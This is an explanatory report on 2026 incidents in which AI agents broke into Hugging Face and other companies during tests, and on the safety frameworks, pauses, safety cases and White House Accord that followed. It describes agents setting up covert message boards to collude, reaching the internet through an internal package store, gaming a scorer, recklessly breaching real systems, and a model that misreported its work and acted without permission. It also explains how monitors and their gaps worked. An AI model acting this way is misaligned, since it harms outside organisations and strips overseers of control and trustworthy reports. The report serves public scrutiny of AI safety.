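# How Silicon Valley responded to demands for safety reviews of AI models after the 2026 security incidents

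## The 2026 security incidents and the reviews people demanded

A safety review of an AI model is a structured check for serious risks in the model or in its developer's practices. The developer can run the review itself or have a government body or private testing firm do it. Safety reviews became a pressing political issue in the United States in July 2026, when OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems during a test. Over the next two months, similar cases came to light at Anthropic, Meta and Google. Policy groups, members of Congress and more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked for stricter checks or for the means to slow development, and the developers and their investors had to respond.

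### From training to release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In the summer of 2026, frontier models included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. An agent is a model that takes actions with tools, such as running code or using the internet, over many steps. An agent can carry out a computer network break-in that a chatbot could only describe.

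Developers therefore run agents in sandboxes. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a sandbox as an isolated virtual computer that carries out a model's actions while restricting what code the model can run and whether it can affect the outside world. OpenAI also switches off internet access for some tasks. But agents in its sandboxes could still install software packages from a store that OpenAI hosted internally, and the store had its own internet connection.

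Before releasing a model, a developer trains it and tests what it can do. In reinforcement learning, which is one part of training, the model attempts many tasks, and software rewards the attempts that score well. A model can learn to score well without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. Evaluations then measure the model's abilities. Capture-the-flag is a common format for computer security, in which testers hide secret information (the flag) on another machine and instruct the model to break in and fetch it. Testers usually switch off the safeguards that a released product would have, to measure the model's underlying ability. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that this testing takes place before release because nobody yet knows what the model is capable of. The results help the developer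 choose safeguards. The developer also reports the results in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model. Developers build some models only for their own research and never release them.

### Outside review before July 2026

The federal government already had a body for testing frontier models, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which examines models that developers submit voluntarily. On 5 May 2026 the department announced that Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI would submit new models before deploying them. A week later the details were gone from the department's website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). Congress had never formally settled the centre's legal status, PYMNTS noted, and its director, Chris Fall, had taken over after the abrupt departure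 of Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher.

The limits of such testing had already become clear in April, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), CAISI's British counterpart, tested the model's safeguards and found a universal jailbreak, a method for getting round them, after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version. In Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), Shakeel Hashim acknowledged that the model might be perfectly safe, but complained that the public had only OpenAI's word for it and that no company was obliged to listen to the testers it invited in.

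The Trump administration issued an executive order on 2 June. In a July letter reported by MeriTalk, policy groups urged the White House to build on that order by setting up a rules-based process for assessing the risks of advanced AI.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, grew out of events that began inside OpenAI two months earlier. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a note in the internal software store asking other agents for a missing file. OpenAI had not enabled communication between agents in many of these training environments, and the research models in training were not for public release. Agents gradually came to use the store as a message board, and on 26 May one of them used the store to reach the internet.

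An OpenAI team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the next stage did not understand why either mattered. On 4 July, heavy agent traffic knocked out the store. Staff opened a security incident the following day, blocked a route they knew about and later rebuilt the store, which also happened to wipe the message board. Then they resumed cybersecurity testing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the company's technical report as a record of several missed warnings. The dates support that description, since six weeks passed between the first sighting and the attack.

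On 8 July OpenAI started running ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software to retrieve a flag. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, some of which may have no solution. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. That evening one of them, stuck on an impossible task, set up a new message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on the board by 13 July and more than 70,000 messages and files. The three, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, had worked from records at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board were among the 198 its models had never solved.

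On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. The next day agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, and about 700 of the 1,200 joined the attack. By 12 July they had spread across several clusters of machines. Activity then fell, largely because many of the agents' runs had ended. Between 13 and 19 July other agents turned back to OpenAI's network and gained administrator control of a research cluster.

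OpenAI's first disclosure, on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026), described models searching for the answers to a test called ExploitGym. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out within hours how to generate the flags, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about the automatic scorer, which the agents expected to reject a flag obtained by cheating. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack did not raise their scores. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI says it never intended to release and has since deactivated. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, attributed roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol.

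Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July in *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026) and reported it to law enforcement, without knowing whose model was responsible. The intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no tampering with the models and datasets that its users download. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm only on 19 July. OpenAI learned that it was the source when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

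### Breaches at other developers

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, starting on 23 July. Anthropic went through 141,006 test runs and within a day had identified three cases in which a Claude model entered the systems of real organisations. All three occurred in a test environment built by Irregular, an Israeli start-up that tests the security of AI systems. Anthropic had told the model in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

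The breaches at Meta and Google arose from tests by the same firm, Irregular, which said it had notified all the developers concerned in late July. Anthropic published its findings on 30 July. Meta confirmed its case on 5 August, after Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reported it in The Information. Google made nothing public until The Wall Street Journal asked in September. It told the paper that the episode had not warranted disclosure because the model did no damage and stopped once it had recognised the mistake. It also compared the episode to a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding security flaws. If a developer discloses only incidents that cause damage, outsiders cannot count the near misses. Industry observers quoted in Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026) called the episode a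 serious failure of containment.

Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) contrasted the incidents at Anthropic and Meta, where somebody had misconfigured a test, with the one at OpenAI, where agents had found a previously unknown flaw and used it to get out. Anthropic relied on the same distinction in July, when it called its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (the degree to which a model pursues what its developers intend). It partly retracted that description in a later, fuller assessment, which found that its models had read the evidence in a biased way so that they could go on treating real systems as simulated, and that they had acted recklessly to finish the task. The company still held that a correctly sealed environment would have prevented the harm, but the models would have had these faults either way.

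That assessment added a fourth case, from January 2026, which the July search had missed. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as severe. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after testers had deliberately given it internet access.

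| When | Developer and model | Stage | Who was affected | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Anthropic, early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Test | Third parties, not named | Anthropic found it in August while gathering records for METR |
| April 2026 or later | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Test | One company; the model downloaded user data and deleted records | Anthropic searched its records in July |
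| April 2026 or later | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | Test | 15 systems that ran a malicious package, one of them at a security company | The same search |
| April 2026 or later | Anthropic, internal research model | Test | One company's online application | The same search |
| Reported 4 August 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | Test by the UK AI Security Institute | Not stated | The institute reported it |
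| May 2026 | Google, a version of Gemini it has not named | Test | Three companies | Irregular told Google in late July; The Wall Street Journal reported it in September |
| Not stated | Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 | Test | One company; the model changed its internal systems | Mann reported it and Meta confirmed it on 5 August |
| From May 2026 | OpenAI, research models | Training | OpenAI's own software store | A team saw signs in late May; OpenAI described them in August |
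| Not stated | OpenAI, models not named | Test | A few accounts on public online services | OpenAI found them in its review after the Hugging Face attack |

One of these nine cases happened in training and the other eight in tests. The attack on Hugging Face also happened during a test. None of them came from a customer using a finished product. OpenAI's and Anthropic's internal research models were certainly unreleased, as was the early version of Opus 4.6. But in its first statement, OpenAI mentioned GPT-5.6 Sol alongside "an even more capable pre-release model", which implies that Sol was already out. Anthropic has said only that its four cases arose in tests it regularly runs before release.

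Much of the argument about AI safety had concerned whether to release a model. In these cases the harm came before that decision, and in most of them it came from the tests that inform it. The victims were also poorly placed to raise the alarm. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations in its July disclosure, and neither had noticed anything.

### What people asked for

People then made four kinds of demands: an investigation of one incident, a test before release, continuing inspection of the developer, and slower development. Several people who wrote to the government or the companies combined two or more of these.

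The main request in the coalition letter of 30 July was for an investigation. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, and Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of The Alliance for Secure AI, led the letter. Other signatories included independent researchers and people from FAR.AI, Palisade Research, the Future of Life Institute, Public Citizen and Demand Progress Action. "We could not have asked for a clearer warning shot," they wrote. They wanted the administration to work with independent auditors to establish how the Hugging Face breach had happened, whether the existing safeguards and reporting arrangements were adequate, and how to prevent another breach. METR also called for independent inquiries. According to The Decoder, METR thought they should cover which models took part and under what safeguards, whether agents had deceived people or colluded, and whether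 particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. METR conceded that a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

On 7 August Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about the Muse Spark breach and asked for written answers by 7 September (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026). She requested a time-stamped account of events, complete transcripts of the test runs, and the name of any federal agency that Meta had notified. She also asked whether Meta had known if the task could be solved as designed, whether it had told the model not to get round the rules, and who at Meta could approve a test with reduced safeguards. Finally, she asked whether any Meta model had gained unauthorised access before and, if so, why Meta had not disclosed it. An inquiry like this can establish a great deal about a single event, but it starts after the damage is done,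 and this one asked Meta to give its own account.

A pre-release test assesses the model rather than an incident, and it happens whether or not anything has gone wrong. The coalition's proposed process for assessing risks is of this kind, as is Hashim's argument in April that no developer should decide whether its own model is safe to release. Blunt Rochester called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations. Unlike the others, her proposal would regulate how developers run tests as well as what a model must show in them. The incidents lend some support to regulating how tests are run, since more tests in badly sealed environments would mean more chances of a breach. A check at release also would not have covered the internal model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, because OpenAI had no plan to release it.

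Continuing inspection would cover such a model because it examines how the developer trains models, seals its sandboxes, watches its agents and responds to alarms. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that companies like his need independent auditors embedded within them to check their safety measures, according to Ruwitch's NPR report *AI industry leaders call for development to slow down*. An inspector inside OpenAI in late May could in principle have seen the message board six weeks before the attack, but might not have understood it any better than OpenAI's own staff did. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told NPR that the companies' own measures would need government support, because there is a limit to how far the public should trust them to do the right thing.

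The call for a slower pace came first from inside the industry. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter made public on 29 July. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, some of Anthropic's co-founders, and vice presidents at Meta and Google. According to ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a report by CNN, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They were requesting the means to slow development, not a slowdown itself. They worried that capabilities might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and said that society "may need the option to buy time". John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who later started the AI company Thinking Machines,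 said he would like developers to begin designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government became involved.

OpenAI told CNN that it agreed with potentially pacing development and hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic welcomed the broad agreement. Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately reply. Anthropic later distinguished between a company pacing itself and pacing across the field. A company paces itself when it puts safety ahead of speed in its own decisions, for example by pausing a set of tests. Pacing across the field requires several companies and governments to act together, in a way outsiders can verify, so that nobody gains by holding back less than the rest.

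Senator Bernie Sanders went further and asked the companies to suspend development, saying they could no longer control their own models, according to Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*, which cited The Guardian. In his September essay, Amodei called for an intentional global slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI work, all agreed online within days, and some members of Congress renewed their push for legislation. President Trump, asked about the idea during a visit to Ireland, did not seem to favour it. He said the United States was ahead of China in AI and he wanted to keep it that way.

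## The safety frameworks that developers pointed to

OpenAI already had written rules for dangerous models when these demands arrived, and in August it used them to explain how it was handling its next model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the company's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, as a guide to spotting progress in capability and planning its response. In a safety framework like this one, a developer names dangerous capability levels and the safeguards that each one triggers. Anthropic calls its version the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have their own. The companies wrote these documents and can rewrite them, as Anthropic did in February 2026 and OpenAI promised to do in August.

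### From a named risk to a system card

A developer first names a kind of severe harm that a model might make possible. OpenAI tracks biological, chemical and cybersecurity capabilities, and AI's ability to improve itself. The developer then sets a threshold, a capability level at which it must apply stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

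The developer then tests the model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three developers' policies and found that all called for evaluations designed to draw out a model's full capabilities, typically during training and before and after deployment. If the model crosses a threshold, the developer adds safeguards, for example by training it to refuse certain requests, screening what users ask, or protecting the model's files from theft. Senior staff decide whether the remaining risk is low enough for release. The developer then publishes the test results and the safeguards it chose in the system card.

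Developers had promised parts of this process before. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House that included security testing before release, some of it by outsiders. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including xAI, agreed to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they set themselves. The Accord of September 2026 is also voluntary.

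### Who decides and who must stop

Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches the High capability threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At the Critical threshold, it must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends safeguards. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. These rules can require OpenAI to stop, but OpenAI alone judges whether a model has reached a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough.

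The other developers also keep the decision inside the company. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison of the versions in force that year, found that Google DeepMind left the response to a dangerous model to internal councils, such as its AGI Safety Council. Anthropic escalated high-risk cases to its board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in the company that helps choose the board. Under its February 2025 framework, Meta would not release a model at its "high" level and would halt development of one at its "critical" level. xAI relied more on numerical limits. Its August 2025 framework allowed deployment only if the model answered fewer than one in 20 restricted queries.

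Anthropic's policy once included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, but a comprehensive rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped it. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The argument for the change is that if one careful company stops while its rivals carry on, less careful companies set the pace and the public gains little. Anthropic's later distinction between a company pacing itself and pacing across the field is based on the same concern.

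Transformer headlined its article on the rewrite *The end of voluntary pauses*. One objection is that a company is least likely to have a comfortable lead when competition is fiercest, which is also when it is most tempted to hurry. Another is that Anthropic assesses its own lead.

Outsiders test models before release at the developer's invitation. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) described how independent organisations ran their own evaluations on early versions of a model, sometimes with its safeguards removed, while others reviewed OpenAI's methods and specialists tried tasks from their own fields. Before releasing a model that anyone could download and modify, OpenAI changed the experiment it used to estimate the worst misuse in response to reviewers' comments. But the reviewers were advisers, and OpenAI recorded which of their recommendations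 it had adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the rest.

Two companies can also reach different decisions about similar models. In April the UK AI Security Institute judged GPT-5.5 nearly as capable of a cyberattack as Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic kept Mythos from the general public, while OpenAI released a version of GPT-5.5 to everyone and relied on safeguards to block dangerous uses. Transformer pointed out that nothing would stop Anthropic from doing the same.

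### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI applied its framework to the model it released as GPT-6 Astra, from the first alarm to the release. On 6 August, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that the model had Critical cyber capability, and it announced this the next day. Because of this doubt, the company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, and it extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation. It also promised to recommend security controls to outside testing partners for riskier evaluations, which had become urgent because of the breaches in Irregular's test environment.

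Eleven days later, a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company was moving them one by one into more secure environments, starting with safety and alignment work.

OpenAI made the formal designation on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because the answers might have leaked into its training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test too, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In an expert-led assessment, it built an attack that escaped a well-protected browser's sandbox and ran commands on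 the underlying computer.

The framework then required OpenAI to reduce the risk that criminals would misuse Astra and the risk that Astra would take harmful actions nobody had asked for. On misuse, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards, such as automatic filters and the later detection of abusive accounts, would have to catch the rest, about one request in twelve.

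On the second risk, OpenAI built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, planting tempting targets in the surrounding security infrastructure to see whether a model would attack them instead of doing its work. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attacked the targets in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. This result bears directly on what had gone wrong in July, but OpenAI designed the test and ran it on its own model, and a model can behave well because it has recognised a test. OpenAI later told its training teams, in guidelines, to watch for this.

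OpenAI judged that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm, and it released Astra in early September, about four weeks after its first public warning. It initially limited the advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers, and planned to follow with Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders. It also warned users that the new monitoring would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. A Critical designation therefore still allows a release, but the safeguards must meet a higher standard.

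The system card came out with the model, after the decision to release it had been made. David Robinson, who led the writing of the card, resigned about a month later. He had produced the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News' *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, and he argued that the company moved from one launch to the next too quickly to take enough care. He thought new rules would not be enough without a change of culture. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that Astra's system card was itself full of alarming findings for anyone willing to see them. If he is right, a developer can report a model's problems candidly and still release it.

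### The pauses and the shelved model

Developers still paused work voluntarily after February. OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some of their work in the summer, and OpenAI did so repeatedly.

| Company and work halted | Reason | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: running frontier models on research clusters with code execution or internet tools | The attack on Hugging Face | Case by case, under new controls |
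| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment | The same | After two weeks |
| OpenAI: Astra work below the new security standard | Possible Critical capability, 7 August | Gradually; much of it was still paused on 18 August |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Both of the above | 28 August |
| OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model reached the internet in September | 1 October |
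| Anthropic: external cybersecurity evaluations and higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | The breaches during its tests | Unclear for some of the work |

The September pause began less than a month after OpenAI had restarted its largest training run under the new security requirements. A research model had used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI contained the incident and then set teams of agents to attack its own research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that those agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, using previously unknown software flaws and OpenAI's configuration mistakes. OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors, which does not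 rule out routes that were harder to exploit or that the monitors would detect.

OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training after 11 days, but outsiders did not learn of it for three weeks. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* dates the announcement to 23 October. By then OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents that it had found in a wider search of past records.

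In its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It is unclear whether all of that work has resumed.

In a separate decision in late September, OpenAI scrapped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not one of the models in the September pause. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two respects, according to passages quoted by Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also continued with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. OpenAI hopes to reuse the base model with further reinforcement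 learning.

The decision is good evidence that internal tests can stop a launch, but weaker evidence that the framework stopped this one, because dishonesty and overstepping are alignment faults and OpenAI's thresholds cover capability. Sam Altman described the decision as normal business, saying users would not have liked the model. OpenAI also had less to lose by cancelling than it might have, because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old. Mowshowitz welcomed the cancellation and argued that Anthropic now had a clear enough lead to hold back its own next top models until the end of the year. A significant lead is the condition for delay in Anthropic's February rewrite.

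### What the frameworks covered in the summer

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development only for models rated Critical. Astra was the first model to receive that rating, so the requirement did not apply to the models that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, which restricts deployment, and it never meant to deploy the research model behind most of the attack.

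OpenAI had a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May to show how its practices fit California's new law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. The framework covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally. It covers internal models only "in some cases", where the risk is that a model evades human oversight. Agents that set up secret message boards might well fit that description, but under this wording OpenAI decides which cases are covered.

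OpenAI's practice followed the same pattern. In August, it conceded that it had not monitored all the training and other runs in which models used tools. It had concentrated on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning, which it considered the riskiest work. It has since tested its production safeguards against the July events and believes that those in use at the time would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. If so, OpenAI already had an adequate defence but was not using it where its agents were trying hardest to break into systems. Testers have much less reason to remove the monitoring around a model than to remove its restrictions.

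The Critical threshold was also a poor guide to this danger because it concerns attacks on well-protected systems. The agents in July got into Hugging Face after one of them found working credentials exposed on the internet, which a model far below the threshold could have used. The breaches at Anthropic, Meta and Google took even less skill to begin, because the test environment was already open to the internet.

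Better tests would only partly help. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published the day before the company disclosed its role in the attack, described a model trained for long tasks. In limited internal use, the model failed in ways the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not caught. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before it let some staff use the model again. Anthropic raised a similar concern in November, arguing that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves in the real world, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

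The frameworks deserve some credit for August, when OpenAI acted on a written rule for unreleased models before it was sure that Astra met the definition. But the rule came into play too late for the models that did the harm. In October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) made the general point that progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, especially now that risks were emerging during development. The institute offered to help companies work out better practice and said it was not seeking to impose requirements.

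### Safety cases for training runs

On 18 August OpenAI said it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported this as a rewrite. OpenAI already required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. The most serious alerts page staff, whom OpenAI expects to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

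On 28 September, OpenAI made a larger proposal in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It argued that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and traces the method to safety-critical industries. Safety cases are less commonly applied to training, though *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already suggested that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy.

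A threshold lets work continue until a test shows that the model is dangerous, whereas a safety case requires the team to show that continuing is safe enough before work proceeds. OpenAI called the safety case approach an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that AI developers would struggle to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

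*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜淑情 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's AI training safety guidelines. The argument for a training run must cover how the team trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. A colleague then writes a dissent report that looks for flaws in the argument and independently estimates the risk, and the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of research or a research vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run.

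Other provisions apply once training has begun. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the affected run would pause automatically. A newly discovered software flaw that might undermine the safety case would trigger a plan to pause all affected runs. OpenAI would keep tamper-proof records of what agents do in training, evaluation and internal use. It would also give auditors enough access to verify the safety case, and publish its findings after a serious incident. The executives responsible for a run would answer for its safety in their performance reviews. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that developers should be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model's output, for instance to train or grade another model, so they can undo the effects.

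Some of these measures would have helped in the summer. A team writing a containment argument in May would have had to account for the internal software store and its internet connection, and anyone writing a dissent report would have had a reason to ask about it. The automatic pause might have helped less. It would not take effect if a manager acknowledged an alert but misread it, and the leaders who handled the warning signs in the spring misjudged them.

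The proposal also requires a safety case for training runs, but the Hugging Face attack took place during an evaluation. The monitoring and record-keeping rules cover evaluations, but under OpenAI's wording a team could start one without first making a full safety case. To close this gap, the proposal would need to require a safety case for any run that gives a frontier model tools and a reason to attack something.

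The veto is probably the biggest change in who decides. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, while under the guidelines a single senior reviewer could halt a run even if the others objected. But all the reviewers work for OpenAI, which can change the procedure. Mowshowitz was unsure that the guidelines would be enough, but thought that fully implementing them would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of where the industry stood.

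OpenAI said in September that it was already putting the guidelines into effect and working on a framework to codify them. In mid-November, Business Standard still described OpenAI's tests as part of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the company's safeguards at each stage: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after release. That month OpenAI also engaged the first embedded evaluators, who are to examine models during training and internal use. OpenAI describes their work as a complement to its safety cases.

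## The White House Accord and its deadlines

The developers could also point to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, after a lunch at the White House. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (2026), so the Accord applies to today's models. It is voluntary and has no legal force, but Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution".

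### The four layers

The accord is 308 words long, according to ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026), an Associated Press report. Trump posted it on Truth Social, and Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quote most of it. The accord starts from the principle that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely, then lists four "layers of controls and audits".

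The first layer consists of internal controls. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It must also ensure that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", wording that closely fits the summer's incidents. Covering training goes further than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which requires safeguards during development only for models rated Critical. But most of the breaches happened during evaluations, which the monitoring requirement does not name and only the broader wording about hacking clearly covers.

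Under the second clause, each company assigns an internal team to check that the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended" and to make sure that any problems are fixed. Under the third, an "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses the same thing. The fourth requires an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and must make sure that the company deals with their findings.

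The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Eastland (2026) noted in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that the companies say in the document what they "should" do, which sounds more like advice than a promise. Its last sentence is firmer, with each company declaring itself "committed to doing this" whether or not anyone requires it.

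For OpenAI and Anthropic, the Accord mostly restated existing plans. Both had already promised to bring in independent evaluators, and OpenAI's board already had a committee overseeing safety decisions.

### What the text leaves undefined

The Accord asks the auditor to assess the company's controls rather than the model, and to judge whether those controls work as intended, which in practice means as the company intended. Its text supports two readings. An auditor who asked only whether OpenAI's monitoring worked as designed could have approved it before July, even though the monitoring did not cover the kind of evaluation in which the attack on Hugging Face began. A stricter auditor could cite the first clause and ask whether the controls were good enough to stop models from hacking.

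The Accord also doesn't give the auditor a standard to apply. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord establishes neither a common testing method nor a common, government-appointed auditor. Standards may come out of the signatories' regular meetings, in which case the companies being audited will have written them.

The Accord also does not specify who chooses and pays the auditor. Each company is to "partner with" one, so presumably the company does both. That alone need not ruin an audit, since companies also pay their financial auditors. But a listed American company must put a board committee in charge of hiring its financial auditor, who follows published accounting rules and is supervised by a regulator. The Accord includes a board committee but does not give it the power to hire the auditor, and it provides for no comparable rules or regulator.

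Reports under the Accord go to the board committee. No clause requires a company to publish an auditor's findings, report an incident to the government or warn an organisation whose systems its model has broken into. The Accord promises that its four layers will give the public confidence, but the public might see only an announcement that an audit took place. Google could have kept quiet about its Gemini breaches until September without violating any of the four clauses.

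The Accord also sets no penalty for a breach, so a company that ignored a clause would risk only embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure. If an auditor found a serious fault, the company would have to fix it, but the Accord does not require it to stop training or withdraw the model in the meantime.

The pact also does not cover several large technology companies. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, among those who attended the White House meeting but did not sign. Microsoft had agreed in May to submit its new models to CAISI, the federal testing centre, so companies that did not sign may still accept some outside review.

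### How it came about

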